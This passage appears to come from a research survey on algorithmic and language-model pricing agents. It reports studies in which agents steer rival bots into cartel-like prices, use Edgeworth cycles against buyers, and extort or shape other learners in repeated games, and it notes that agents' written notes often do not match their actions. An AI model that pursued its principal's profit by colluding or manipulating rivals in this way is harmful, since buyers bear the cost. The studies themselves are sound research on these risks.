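For example, suppose two sites sell the same map in whole-dollar prices. A learning algorithm sets one site's price, and a bot sets the other's at $1 less than the learner's last price. Each round, one buyer takes the cheaper offer, paying at most $10. If the learner stays at $10, the bot charges $9 and makes every sale. The learner does better by charging $8, which undercuts the bot's $9, and then $6, which undercuts its $7. With the bot now at $5, the learner gives up one sale by returning to $10, which brings the bot back to $9. The learner averages $4.67 a round by repeating this cycle, more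 than it would make by cutting its price further before returning to $10.

Buyers in this example pay $8, $6 and $5 in turn for a map that costs nothing to supply. These prices are lower than a steady $9 but well above a competitive price. Two learners can also produce price cycles above the competitive level. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated Q-learners that take turns setting prices, and found that they settled into such cycles more often as the number of possible prices grew.

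### What happens when one firm upgrades

Wang and colleagues ask which program a firm should choose against a learner. Xu used Q-learners to test the theorem that neither firm's price falls when one of two rule-using firms switches to a learner. Xu ran 1,000 simulations for each of four rules, in nearly the same market as Wang and colleagues used. In the table, 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the profit each firm would make if both charged the monopoly price.

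| Rule the other firm keeps | Learner's price | Rule-user's price | Learner's gain | Rule-user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the rival's last price | 1.70 | 1.59 | 18% | 85% |
| Undercut by one step | 1.92 | 1.89 | 84% | 115% |
| Monopoly price if the rival charged it last round, otherwise the competitive price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 100% | 100% |
| Match the rival, up to a cap of 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 61% | 61% |

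Every run ended at the prices the theory predicts. Under the first two rules, the firm that did not upgrade gained more than the firm that did. The undercutting bot earned more than a cartel member would, because it took customers from a rival charging the monopoly price. In three of the four cases, prices fell early in training and rose later, so someone watching only the start would have seen what looked like healthy competition.

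Xu then let the second firm upgrade as well. When the second firm gave up an undercutting rule, its gain fell by about 30 percentage points, while the first firm's hardly changed. If the second firm went back to its rule, prices returned to the level in the table, regardless of when it had switched. The outcome is more predictable when one firm follows a fixed rule than when both firms learn.

The price the learner reaches still depends on its settings. With less exploration, the learner facing the undercutting rule stopped at about 1.77 to 1.81, and some runs ended in cycles. Better starting values in the table brought it back to the predicted price. When Xu made the learner value the next round's profit at half the current round's, it settled at about 1.70.

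### Steering without a plan

A Q-learner's table contains one number for each combination of past prices and next price. It doesn't describe the bot's rule or record what buyers lose. The program is still steering the bot, because the same code would settle on $4 if it trained against a map site that always charged $4.

This is awkward for any account that bases blame on what the agent was trying to do. Under such an account, the Q-learner would be blameless and a language-model agent that worked out the same price in words would be at fault, although map buyers lose $28 a day in either case. Firms would also have a reason to prefer software whose workings nobody can read as a plan.

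However, people chose to reward the program only for its own profit, let it see the rival's prices and leave it running. A firm that knows its rival uses a matching bot can use Xu's theorem to predict the result before the program sets any prices. The ability to predict the result seems a fairer basis for blame than intention, though it is a weaker one when the firm doesn't know what software its rival uses.

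The seller with the more capable pricing software isn't always the one more to blame. Wang and colleagues advise sellers facing advanced pricing software to use a simple rule. A seller who follows that advice is counting on the rival's learning algorithm to raise prices, while the rival may only have asked its algorithm for higher profits.

### What the simulations leave open

The researchers made high prices easier to find than they would be for a real seller, who doesn't know what the competitive and monopoly prices are. In Wang and colleagues' main market, the learner can only choose prices from the competitive price up to the monopoly price, so it can't start a price war below that range or overshoot the monopoly price. Xu's programs can go just one step beyond either end of the range.

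Real markets also change while a program is learning. When Calvano and colleagues let another seller enter and leave at random, their learners' gain fell below 60 per cent of the maximum. When Wang and colleagues varied demand at random, the bot still outperformed a second learner, but those changes had no trend. A new product or a rise in suppliers' costs could make much of a learner's table obsolete. Many firms instead use software that estimates a demand curve from past sales and picks the price that looks best today. A Q-learning experiment can't show how such programs would respond to a bot, or how many shops run a learner against a bot.

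Learning time is the most serious obstacle. At one round every 15 minutes, 40,000 rounds take nearly 14 months, and the seller loses profit on every bad price it tries. The learner in Xu's main runs would still be choosing more than a third of its prices at random after a million rounds, which would take 28 years at that pace.

A firm could avoid most of that wait by first training its program in a simulation. This helps only partly when both programs learn, because each pair coordinates in its own way. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A standard matching bot should be much easier to prepare for, since it follows the same rule in every shop that installs it. A learner could do most of its training against a copy of the bot, provided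 that the firm had a good estimate of its customers' demand.

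## What language-model agents do against fixed pricing rules

A Q-learner needs so many rounds because it starts out knowing nothing about markets. A language model has already learned a good deal about prices and competition from its training text, and a firm can set it to pricing with a few sentences of instructions. Two studies from October 2026 examined how such models behave against simple bots. One used a commercial model with no special training in pricing. In the other, researchers trained small models against bots and examined what the models had learned.

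Both studies build on an earlier experiment that had no bots in it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. In each round, each agent received up to 100 rounds of data on both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, along with the notes it had written in the previous round. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. Its instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority. They did not suggest cooperating with the rival or mention that the rival was a program.

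Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. Prices settled above the competitive level under both, but were lower when the instructions included a statement that undercutting usually sells more. Replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war raised its next price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

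### A prompted agent and two simple bots

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, put an agent of this kind into a more competitive market, where two sellers offer identical goods. In each round, all 1,000 buyers take the cheaper offer, or split evenly if the prices are equal. In the prices shown to the agent, an item costs €2 to supply and no buyer will pay more than €7.20. The sellers choose from 21 prices, 26 cents apart, and ordinary competition would keep prices at €2.52 or below.

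The agent used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and chose a price every round. It could see the rival's past prices but not the rule that set them. Each pairing with a bot ran only once. Because a language model's answers are partly random, these runs show what such an agent can do but not how often it would do it.

The first bot raises its price one step after a round with a sale and lowers it one step after a round without one. From round 3 on, the agent charged the same price as the bot. The two set their prices at the same time, so the agent had to anticipate the bot's next step. Each tie gave the bot half the buyers, so the bot raised its price another step, and the agent did the same. In round 21 both reached €7.20, the price at which buyers get no surplus, and they stayed there until the run ended at round 100.

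The bot moves only one step per round, so the agent could hardly have raised its price faster. At one round every 15 minutes, the climb would take about five hours. The Q-learner that faced an undercutting bot in Wang and colleagues' simulations would have needed nearly 14 months at that pace, but the bots and markets were different.

The agent found a way to raise the bot's price but could have earned more from it. At the ceiling, the agent and the bot's owner each make €2,600 a round. If the agent had stayed one step lower, at €6.94, it would have won every buyer in one round and half of them in the next, as the bot dropped a step and came back up. It would then have made about €3,700 a round on average.

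The second bot charges one step less than the agent's last price. Leading it to a steady high price is hopeless when the goods are identical, because the bot would take every buyer. The agent instead went back to the ceiling every five rounds and then cut its price ahead of the bot. The reported profits fit the following cycle almost exactly:

| Round of the cycle | Agent's price | Bot's price | Who sells |
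|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €7.20 | €4.86 | Bot |
| 2 | €6.68 | €6.94 | Agent |
| 3 | €6.16 | €6.42 | Agent |
| 4 | €5.64 | €5.90 | Agent |
| 5 | €5.12 | €5.38 | Agent |

This is an Edgeworth price cycle, like the one in the map example. The agent took 84 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit before the run stopped at round 86 of a planned 100. It averaged 58 per cent of what a monopolist would make, close to the long-run maximum of 60 per cent for any strategy against this bot. Buyers paid about €5.60 on average. Even the bot's owner made more than it would have under competition.

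When products differed more, the agent kept prices high against an undercutting bot, as the Q-learners had. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92, the agent charged about 1.94 on average and the bot about 1.91. These averages come from two runs, and the bot opened at the monopoly price, so the agent only had to keep prices high, not raise them.

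Bichler and colleagues also paired the agent with a rival that charged the monopoly price in every round, whatever the agent did. In those three runs the agent's price averaged about 1.67, close to the most profitable price against such a rival. This is close to a direct test of steering. The agent undercut the rival when the rival's high price was fixed, but kept its own price high when the rival's price depended on it.

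### Rivals that the agent could not lead

The agent did much worse against some learning algorithms. The table gives its results in the market with identical goods, again from one run each. In this market the sellers' profit comes directly out of the buyers' surplus, so the last column also shows how much of it they lost.

| Rival | Agent's share of the sellers' profit | Sellers' combined profit, compared with a monopolist's |
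|---|---|---|
| Bot that goes up after a sale and down after none | 50% | 90% |
| The same bot with random variation | 62% | 55% |
| Bot that undercuts the agent's last price | 84% | 69% |
| Exp3, which learns only from its own profits | 63% | 32% |
| PPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 66% | 38% |
| Coin betting, a full-information learner | 29% | 54% |
| Weighted fictitious play, a full-information learner | 46% | 21% |
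| Regret matching, a full-information learner | 75% | 16% |

A *full-information learner* uses the rival's price after each round to work out what every other price would have earned, so it quickly finds a profitable undercut. Coin betting, one such learner, stayed one or two steps below the agent's high prices for about 200 rounds. The agent was trying to get coin betting to match those prices, but it eventually gave up and both prices fell. Coin betting took 71 per cent of the profit.

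Weighted fictitious play, which picks the best reply to the prices it expects from its rival, also finished ahead of the agent. The agent earned the larger share against regret matching, but mostly at prices close to cost. At one point the agent raised its price to the ceiling and kept it there for 45 rounds, but the rival never matched it. Buyers lost the most when the agent played against the three simple bots.

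In the best-replicated result from Bichler and colleagues, an agent profited by charging less. They gave the same model a setup that was cheaper to run, in which it made a decision only once every 25 rounds. It received a summary of how each of its own prices had done, but not the rival's prices, and returned a set of probabilities that a program used to draw the next 25 prices.

This *summary agent* played against four algorithms that learn only from their own results. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds against each, it took 71 to 72 per cent of the profit on average. In the last tenth of the rounds, it set the lower price 57 to 60 per cent of the time, and buyers kept 72 to 84 per cent of the surplus. It profited because its rivals were slow to stop experimenting with high prices. A firm could therefore have good reason to buy a language-model agent that never raises anyone's prices. Bichler and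 colleagues did not pair the summary agent with the two simple bots, so it might still have led them to raise their prices.

### What the agent sees

The two agents used the same model but set very different prices when each played a copy of itself. In the market with identical goods, buyers got 15 per cent of the surplus from two copies of the first agent and 95 per cent from two copies of the summary agent. To find out why, Bichler and colleagues started from the first agent and changed one feature at a time in the market with different products, running each version five times.

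| What both agents receive | Average price | Consumer surplus per round |
|---|---|---|
| Round-by-round history with the rival's prices | 1.91 | 33.7 |
| Round-by-round history without the rival's prices | 1.73 | 49.6 |
| Summary with the rival's prices | 1.71 | 50.7 |
| Summary without the rival's prices | 1.61 | 59.2 |
| Summary without the rival's prices, with a set of probabilities every 50 rounds | 1.53 | 66.1 |
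| *For comparison: competitive outcome* | 1.47 | 71.5 |

Making the agent return probabilities instead of a single price did not lower prices by itself. Shortening the history to five rounds did not lower them either, as long as those rounds were listed one by one with the rival's prices. The order of events probably matters more than the length of the record, because the agent can see from a list of recent rounds that the rival raised its price after the agent did, but cannot see this from a table of average results for each price.

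Results varied a lot across the five runs with rival prices hidden. In one, prices stayed nearly as high as when both agents could see everything. In one separate run with identical goods, an agent that saw only its own results played against an agent that kept returning to a high price. The first agent found from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, raised its price, and took 71 per cent of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

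These experiments paired language models with each other. Hiding prices might have even less effect when the rival is a matching bot because, as Schwartz pointed out, a program can learn to reach the monopoly price against such a bot from its own profits alone.

#### What the agents wrote about their rivals

Bichler and colleagues searched the agents' notes for set phrases. For the first agent, 94 per cent of the notes contained a remark about the rival, such as how it might respond, how to avoid a price war or when to reset to a higher price. Of the summary agent's notes, 34 per cent contained such a remark, and 98 per cent discussed which of its own prices had sold well or badly. In its notes, the first agent sometimes rejected an undercut that would have been profitable immediately, on the grounds that the rival would then lower its future prices.

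How often the agents mentioned their rival varied with what they could see. In the one-change-at-a-time experiments, agents with round-by-round histories and visible rival prices mentioned the rival in 96 to 99 per cent of their notes, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for agents with summaries and hidden rival prices. An agent that receives no information about its rival has little to write about it. The search also counts wording, which may not match the agent's reasons for setting a price.

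The evidence is mixed on how far to trust such notes. Fish and colleagues changed prices by changing the notes, so the text has some influence. But Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that many agents write about price wars but do nothing when a rival cuts its price. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and it did match a rival's cut. Several open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses but never retaliated. A remark about the rival is therefore a reason to check an agent's behaviour, but on its own it is weak evidence of steering.

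### Small models trained against bots

Tran and Yu's main experiments relied on training rather than instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model from Alibaba, in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Their prompt described the market and gave the goal of earning the highest total profit, with no mention of competition, collusion or punishment.

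Training ran in sessions of 16 rounds. The training program credited each price with the profit from the round in which it was set and from later rounds, using a discount factor of 0.9. It compared that total with the average for a group of eight parallel sessions and made prices that beat the average more likely. For comparison, Tran and Yu trained short-sighted versions in which each price was credited only with the current round's profit.

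The untrained model typically charged about 8.60 for something that cost 1 to supply, and earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit. After training against copies of itself, it charged 1.50, just above the competitive price, regardless of what its rival did.

#### Against a bot that copies

The agent was next trained against a tit-for-tat bot. It learned to hold the monopoly price, where it earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, and it kept prices high in all three training runs. The short-sighted version instead lowered its price to about 1.48, because its training rewarded the brief gain from a price cut without counting the loss once the bot matched it.

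The model's prices before training were above the monopoly price, so the agent reached that price by lowering its own. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent that started at the competitive price would have gotten the bot to raise its prices. A Q-learner that starts there has to go through some unprofitable rounds first, and a language model that rarely tries higher prices might never get through them.

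Two other small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, also kept prices high against the bot. Their prices ended 85 and 80 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, respectively. The Qwen model kept charging a few cents less than the bot's last price. In a 16-round session, this earned slightly more than keeping its price unchanged, because the bot was always one round behind.

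Tran and Yu then paired the agents with copies of themselves and forced one copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one round. Agents trained against tit-for-tat charged 2.00, twice their cost, and did not react to the cut, and the copy that made it profited. Like Wang and colleagues' Q-learner, these agents had learned not to cut prices against the bot, but had not learned to punish a rival that did.

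#### Against a bot that cheats

A third training partner charged the monopoly price but, from the third round on, cut it by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. The agent could stop this bot from cutting for ten rounds by answering a cut with a price war, which meant charging about 1.35 or less in the next round. The war was expensive, but using it every time would have earned the agent about 5 per cent more than the best alternatives.

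The agents did not discover this in any of the nine training runs. They learned to match each cut by copying the bot's last price, which paid off immediately because the bot usually went back up. They tried the war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances per run, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a war and counted it as the agent's own choice, the agents learned to use it in all four of those runs. Q-learners that tried every price also found it in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience. An agent can therefore fail to exploit a bot's weakness only because it has not found it, which is a poor reason to expect restraint later.

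By copying the bot, the agent had become a matching bot itself. In the two runs Tran and Yu tested for this, its copies followed a 10 per cent price increase as fully as a cut, so a steering agent could presumably lead them. In seven of the nine runs, two copies of the agent also charged 2.00 and matched each other's cuts, which nobody had rewarded them for doing. In four of those seven, matching made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable, so the copies were enforcing a high price on each other.

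This enforcement was weak. Two of the four cases were borderline, and in the seven pairs that kept prices high, cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. The copies were charging more than the monopoly price, so when both made a small cut, they moved closer to the most profitable price. In the remaining two runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With only nine runs, the true rate of enforcement could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent.

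The table shows how copies of Qwen3-0.6B behaved after each kind of training.

| Training partner | Profits that counted in training | Price between copies | Reaction to a 10 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | Current and later rounds | 1.50 | None |
| Tit-for-tat bot | Current and later rounds | 2.00 | None |
| Tit-for-tat bot | Current round only | About 1.48 | Almost none |
| Cheating bot | Current and later rounds | 2.00 in seven of nine runs | Full match in those seven |
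| Cheating bot | Current round only | About 1.50 | Almost none |

### Learning from the partner or from the prompt

Tran and Yu trained the same model with the same prompt against different partners. Depending on the partner, the resulting agent charged a low price whatever its rival did, charged a high price whatever its rival did, or copied its rival. Bichler and colleagues did no training but varied what the agent saw. The same model charged close to the monopoly price in one arrangement and close to the competitive price in another.

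The prompted agent also adapted to its partner, but within a single run, using the history it was shown. It matched one bot, cycled against the other and undercut a rival with a fixed price. The trained agents carried their habits into markets where those habits no longer made sense. An agent trained against tit-for-tat kept charging 2.00 against a copy of itself, although the copy would not have punished a price cut. A pricing model trained in a simulation full of matching bots may therefore keep charging high prices when it faces other rivals. A firm that buys the model might not know what it was trained against.

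Training did not stop the prompt from influencing the agents' prices, either. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the instructions, with no explanation. Of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B, 16 opened at exactly that price at least 97 per cent of the time, and 12 then charged it in at least 90 per cent of all rounds. None opened at 1.34 without the line. When the researchers multiplied all prices and costs by ten, the model trained against copies of itself still added only 0.50 to its cost, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

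Prompted models can be just as sensitive. Changing the currency unit shifted relative prices in six of the seven setups that Tran and Yu tested with their own prompt. When they ran GPT-5.2 under Fish and colleagues' instructions, only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and profits were not clearly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their finding of high prices holds for GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu's sessions lasted 100 rounds instead of 300, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end, so their shorter length may explain some of the disagreement.

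## Steering opponents that learn in a predictable way

Anyone who knows a matching bot's rule can predict its next price. Knowing a learning algorithm's rule lets them predict how its behaviour will change after each result. If the algorithm repeats whatever has worked, another agent can influence it by choosing what works. In Brown and MacKay's model, a fast firm did this to a slow seller that was experimenting with its prices.

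Most research on steering learners uses the prisoner's dilemma instead of a market. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

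### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a strategy that remembers only one round can force an opponent to accept an unfair share of the rewards. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this.

An extortioner of this kind cooperates with probability *p*₁ if both players cooperated in the last round, *p*₂ if only the extortioner did, *p*₃ if only the opponent did, and *p*₄ if neither did. Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these outcomes over a long game.

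The extortioner cooperates in a share *v*₁ + *v*₂ of the rounds. Since it bases each choice on the round before, that share must also equal *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

(*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0

This holds whatever the opponent does. The opponent influences the shares, but the extortioner alone sets the four numbers that multiply them. Suppose it sets each of those numbers to

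φ × [(own payoff − *P*) − χ × (other's payoff − *P*)]

for the outcome in question. Here *P* is the payoff from mutual defection, χ is the *extortion factor*, and φ is a positive number small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. A player's average score is the sum of its four payoffs, each multiplied by that outcome's share of the rounds. The equation therefore becomes

own score − *P* = χ × (other's score − *P*)

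Press and Dyson derive this relation with determinants, so game theorists call these *zero-determinant strategies*.

With χ = 3, the square bracket equals −4, −13, 7 and 0 for the four outcomes. Press and Dyson set φ to 1/26, so the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 7/26 after only its opponent cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. The table shows the long-run scores against three simple opponents.

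| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's score | Extortioner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The opponent scores most by always cooperating, but it still gets far less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. For every point it gains, the extortioner gains three. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that improved their own scores in small steps against an extortion factor of 5. Every run ended with the opponent cooperating fully and scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, though they proved that remembering more rounds gives the opponent no advantage.

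The extortioner has to leave the opponent some reason to cooperate. As χ rises, the opponent's best score falls towards 1, which it could get by always defecting. At the other extreme, χ = 1, the same formula can give tit-for-tat, one of the best-known strategies for fair cooperation, which leaves the two players with equal scores.

An opponent that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will offer better terms. This works only if the extortioner might change its strategy. Press and Dyson therefore advise a player facing a simple learner to leave the strategy running and "go to lunch". *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against programs that used either extortion or a more generous zero-determinant strategy. Extortion earned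 more when the game was long enough and the people knew they were playing a computer, perhaps because they saw little point in holding out against a machine.

Extortionate strategies do badly against each other. If two players both enforce a factor of 3, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so both players score 1.

### Shaping the opponent's next update

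An extortioner can keep the same strategy while its opponent learns. In *opponent shaping*, an agent instead chooses its actions to influence how the opponent learns, and often changes its own behaviour as the opponent changes. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine how two agents play, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected long-run payoffs. A *naive learner* treats the other agent as fixed and moves its own settings in whichever direction raises its payoff fastest. Mathematically, it changes θ₁ by δ∇₁*V*₁, where δ is the size of its step and ∇₁ is the rate of change with respect to θ₁. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a step of this kind, η∇₂*V*₂, and maximises its own payoff after that step. Its update is

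change in θ₁ = δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

The second term combines how the agent's settings affect the opponent's next step with how that step affects the agent's payoff. It plays the same role as the extra term in the map seller's calculation, except that the map seller changed the bot's next price and LOLA changes what the opponent learns.

Two naive learners usually ended up defecting against each other. LOLA agents paired with each other learned something close to tit-for-tat and mostly cooperated, even though each optimized only its own payoff.

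LOLA looks only one step ahead. The basic version needs the opponent's settings and payoffs, though Foerster and colleagues built another version that estimates the settings from the opponent's behaviour. Each LOLA agent also treats its opponent as a naive learner, even when the opponent is using LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and proposes a correction.

When two agents each try to steer how the other learns, both can do badly. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes that the other will swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports a version in which each driver loses 100 points in a crash. Two LOLA agents averaged about −86 each, because both kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve.

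#### Treating the opponent's learning as the environment

Lu and colleagues replaced LOLA's formula with trial and error. Their method, M-FOS, treats a whole episode of the repeated game as one move in a larger game. After each episode, the opponent updates its strategy by its usual rule, and M-FOS picks its own strategy for the next episode. Training rewards M-FOS for its total payoff over 100 updates, so it can take early losses that make the opponent easier to exploit later. M-FOS doesn't need to be given the opponent's learning rule, but in the prisoner's dilemma it had access to the opponent's current strategy.

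The payoffs in these experiments were −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 0 and a lone cooperator got −3. The table shows average payoffs over the whole learning process.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
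| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against M-FOS, the naive learner did worse than it would have by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. Zero-determinant extortion can't push an opponent below that level in the long run, but M-FOS could because a naive learner needs several updates to change course. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defection and something like extortion, switching each time while the learner was still adapting to the previous strategy.

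Lu and colleagues also removed the delay by testing an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and work out a best response before each episode. M-FOS settled on a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion, without being programmed to use it, and averaged −0.71.

The results against LOLA depended on how Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS. When they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful candidates, M-FOS scored −0.73 and LOLA scored −2.09. When they used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the scores were −1.03 and −1.02, so the two agents were mostly cooperating. If a test finds no exploitation, then, it may only be because the training method used failed to discover it.

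### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Both players used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and answered each round with a single letter. The ordinary learner saw only the last round and updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded the total it earned while the opponent was changing. Its prompt also included a running count of each outcome.

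The researchers ran five games, each with several random starts, and then had the trained pairs play 100 test games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, they used matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. These are the average scores per round:

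| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector scores 4 and a lone cooperator scores 0. The shaper therefore came close to the maximum, more than any extortion strategy could enforce. It first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The opponent could have scored at least 1 a round by always defecting. Because the test games came after training, they don't show how long an opponent that kept learning would have accepted such low scores.

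Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave an ordinary learner a running count like the shaper's, except that it restarted with each episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the learner with the count usually won with one set of letters for the moves, but always lost when its opponent used different letters. The shaper beat that same opponent every time.

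#### The same methods can produce cooperation

In the stag hunt, a shaper improved the result for both players without any change to the game. When two ordinary learners played, both ended up hunting hares in nine of ten runs. With a shaper, both ended up hunting stags and scored about three times as much. Self-interest was enough to motivate the shaper, since it also does best when both hunt stags.

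In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated only after Garcia Segura and colleagues raised its payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Its score of 5.88 includes that bonus, so it doesn't mean that the shaper took twice as much from the game as its opponent. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs. That would have made cooperating its best choice even against an opponent that always defected, so an agent that maximises the players' total can be easy to exploit.

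A single agent can also exploit one opponent and cooperate with another. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to act as an agent's learning rule. After each match, the network takes the agent's payoffs and both players' moves as input, then changes the agent's strategy. It has no access to the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning method.

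Lee and colleagues ran 50 matches of 20 rounds, using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The trained agent and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the agent in 16.4 per cent. When the agent instead played its final strategy from the first match, the learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds. The agent therefore drew the learner into cooperating by the way it changed its strategy over time.

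When two copies of the agent played each other, both cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. But Lee and colleagues had given each copy the pair's average payoff during training, so this cooperation did not come from self-interest alone. The agent's cooperation with its copies is also weak evidence of how it will treat a simpler opponent.

The method was less successful in a more complicated game, where players move around a grid collecting coins. The network learned to behave like an ordinary learning algorithm and did not appear to shape its opponent. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of update they allowed was too restrictive.

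### Raising prices against a no-regret learner

In most of these experiments, the steering agent rewards the opponent for some choices and punishes it for others. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a seller can steer a learning rival towards high prices without reacting to what the rival does.

In the main model, two sellers offer identical goods, and the one with the lower price gets the sale. Ordinary competition would bring the price down almost to cost. One seller, the *learner*, uses a no-regret algorithm, so its long-run profit is at least as high as the best fixed price would have earned. The other seller, the *optimiser*, knows this and chooses its pricing policy accordingly.

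Suppose the product is a map that costs nothing to supply, and the buyer will pay up to $10. The optimiser draws a new price at random each round and ignores everything the learner does. It charges exactly $10 about 37 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a price between $3.68 and $10. It sets the odds so that the chance of its price being higher than any given price *p* below $10 is 3.68/*p*. The learner then faces these choices:

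| Learner's price | Chance of a sale | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 92% | $3.68 |
| $6 | 61% | $3.68 |
| $8 | 46% | $3.68 |
| Just under $10 | 37% | $3.68 |

Cutting the price wins more sales but earns no more money. The optimiser can break the tie by charging $10 very slightly more often, which makes a price just under $10 the learner's best choice. A no-regret learner will eventually charge that price in nearly every round.

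The optimiser then makes the sale whenever its random price is lower, about 63 per cent of the time, and it also averages $3.68 a round. The buyer pays an average of $7.36 for a map that would cost almost nothing under competition. In this simplified version, that is 2/*e*, or about 74 per cent, of the monopoly price, where *e* is about 2.718. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same fraction by computer when the sellers could choose from many prices.

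Their proofs are more general but guarantee much less. If the optimiser earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices evenly at random, the average price is at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however finely the possible prices are spaced. That fraction is only around 1 per cent, but even random pricing can lead to much higher prices. For example, if the optimiser picks any price from $0 to $10 with equal probability, the learner's best price is $5, and the buyer pays $3.75 on average.

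The learner profits from being steered, because an optimiser that earns a good profit must often charge a high price, which the learner can undercut. A no-regret learner earns at least as much as it would by keeping to one good undercutting price. Its owner, like the owner of a matching bot, therefore has little reason to replace it.

If an investigator forced the learner to cut its price, the optimiser would not change its own prices, so the investigator would find none of the punishment that marks genuine collusion. The high price needn't be a mistake by either seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that each seller's program can be a near-best response to the other's if the learner has a stronger guarantee, known as *no swap regret*. With this guarantee, the learner could not have gained much by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging $5 whenever it had charged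 $6.

When both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices become competitive. The same happens when both use one of the many standard no-regret algorithms that favour whichever price has the best average record. Testing such an algorithm against a copy of itself would therefore give no warning of what happens against an optimiser.

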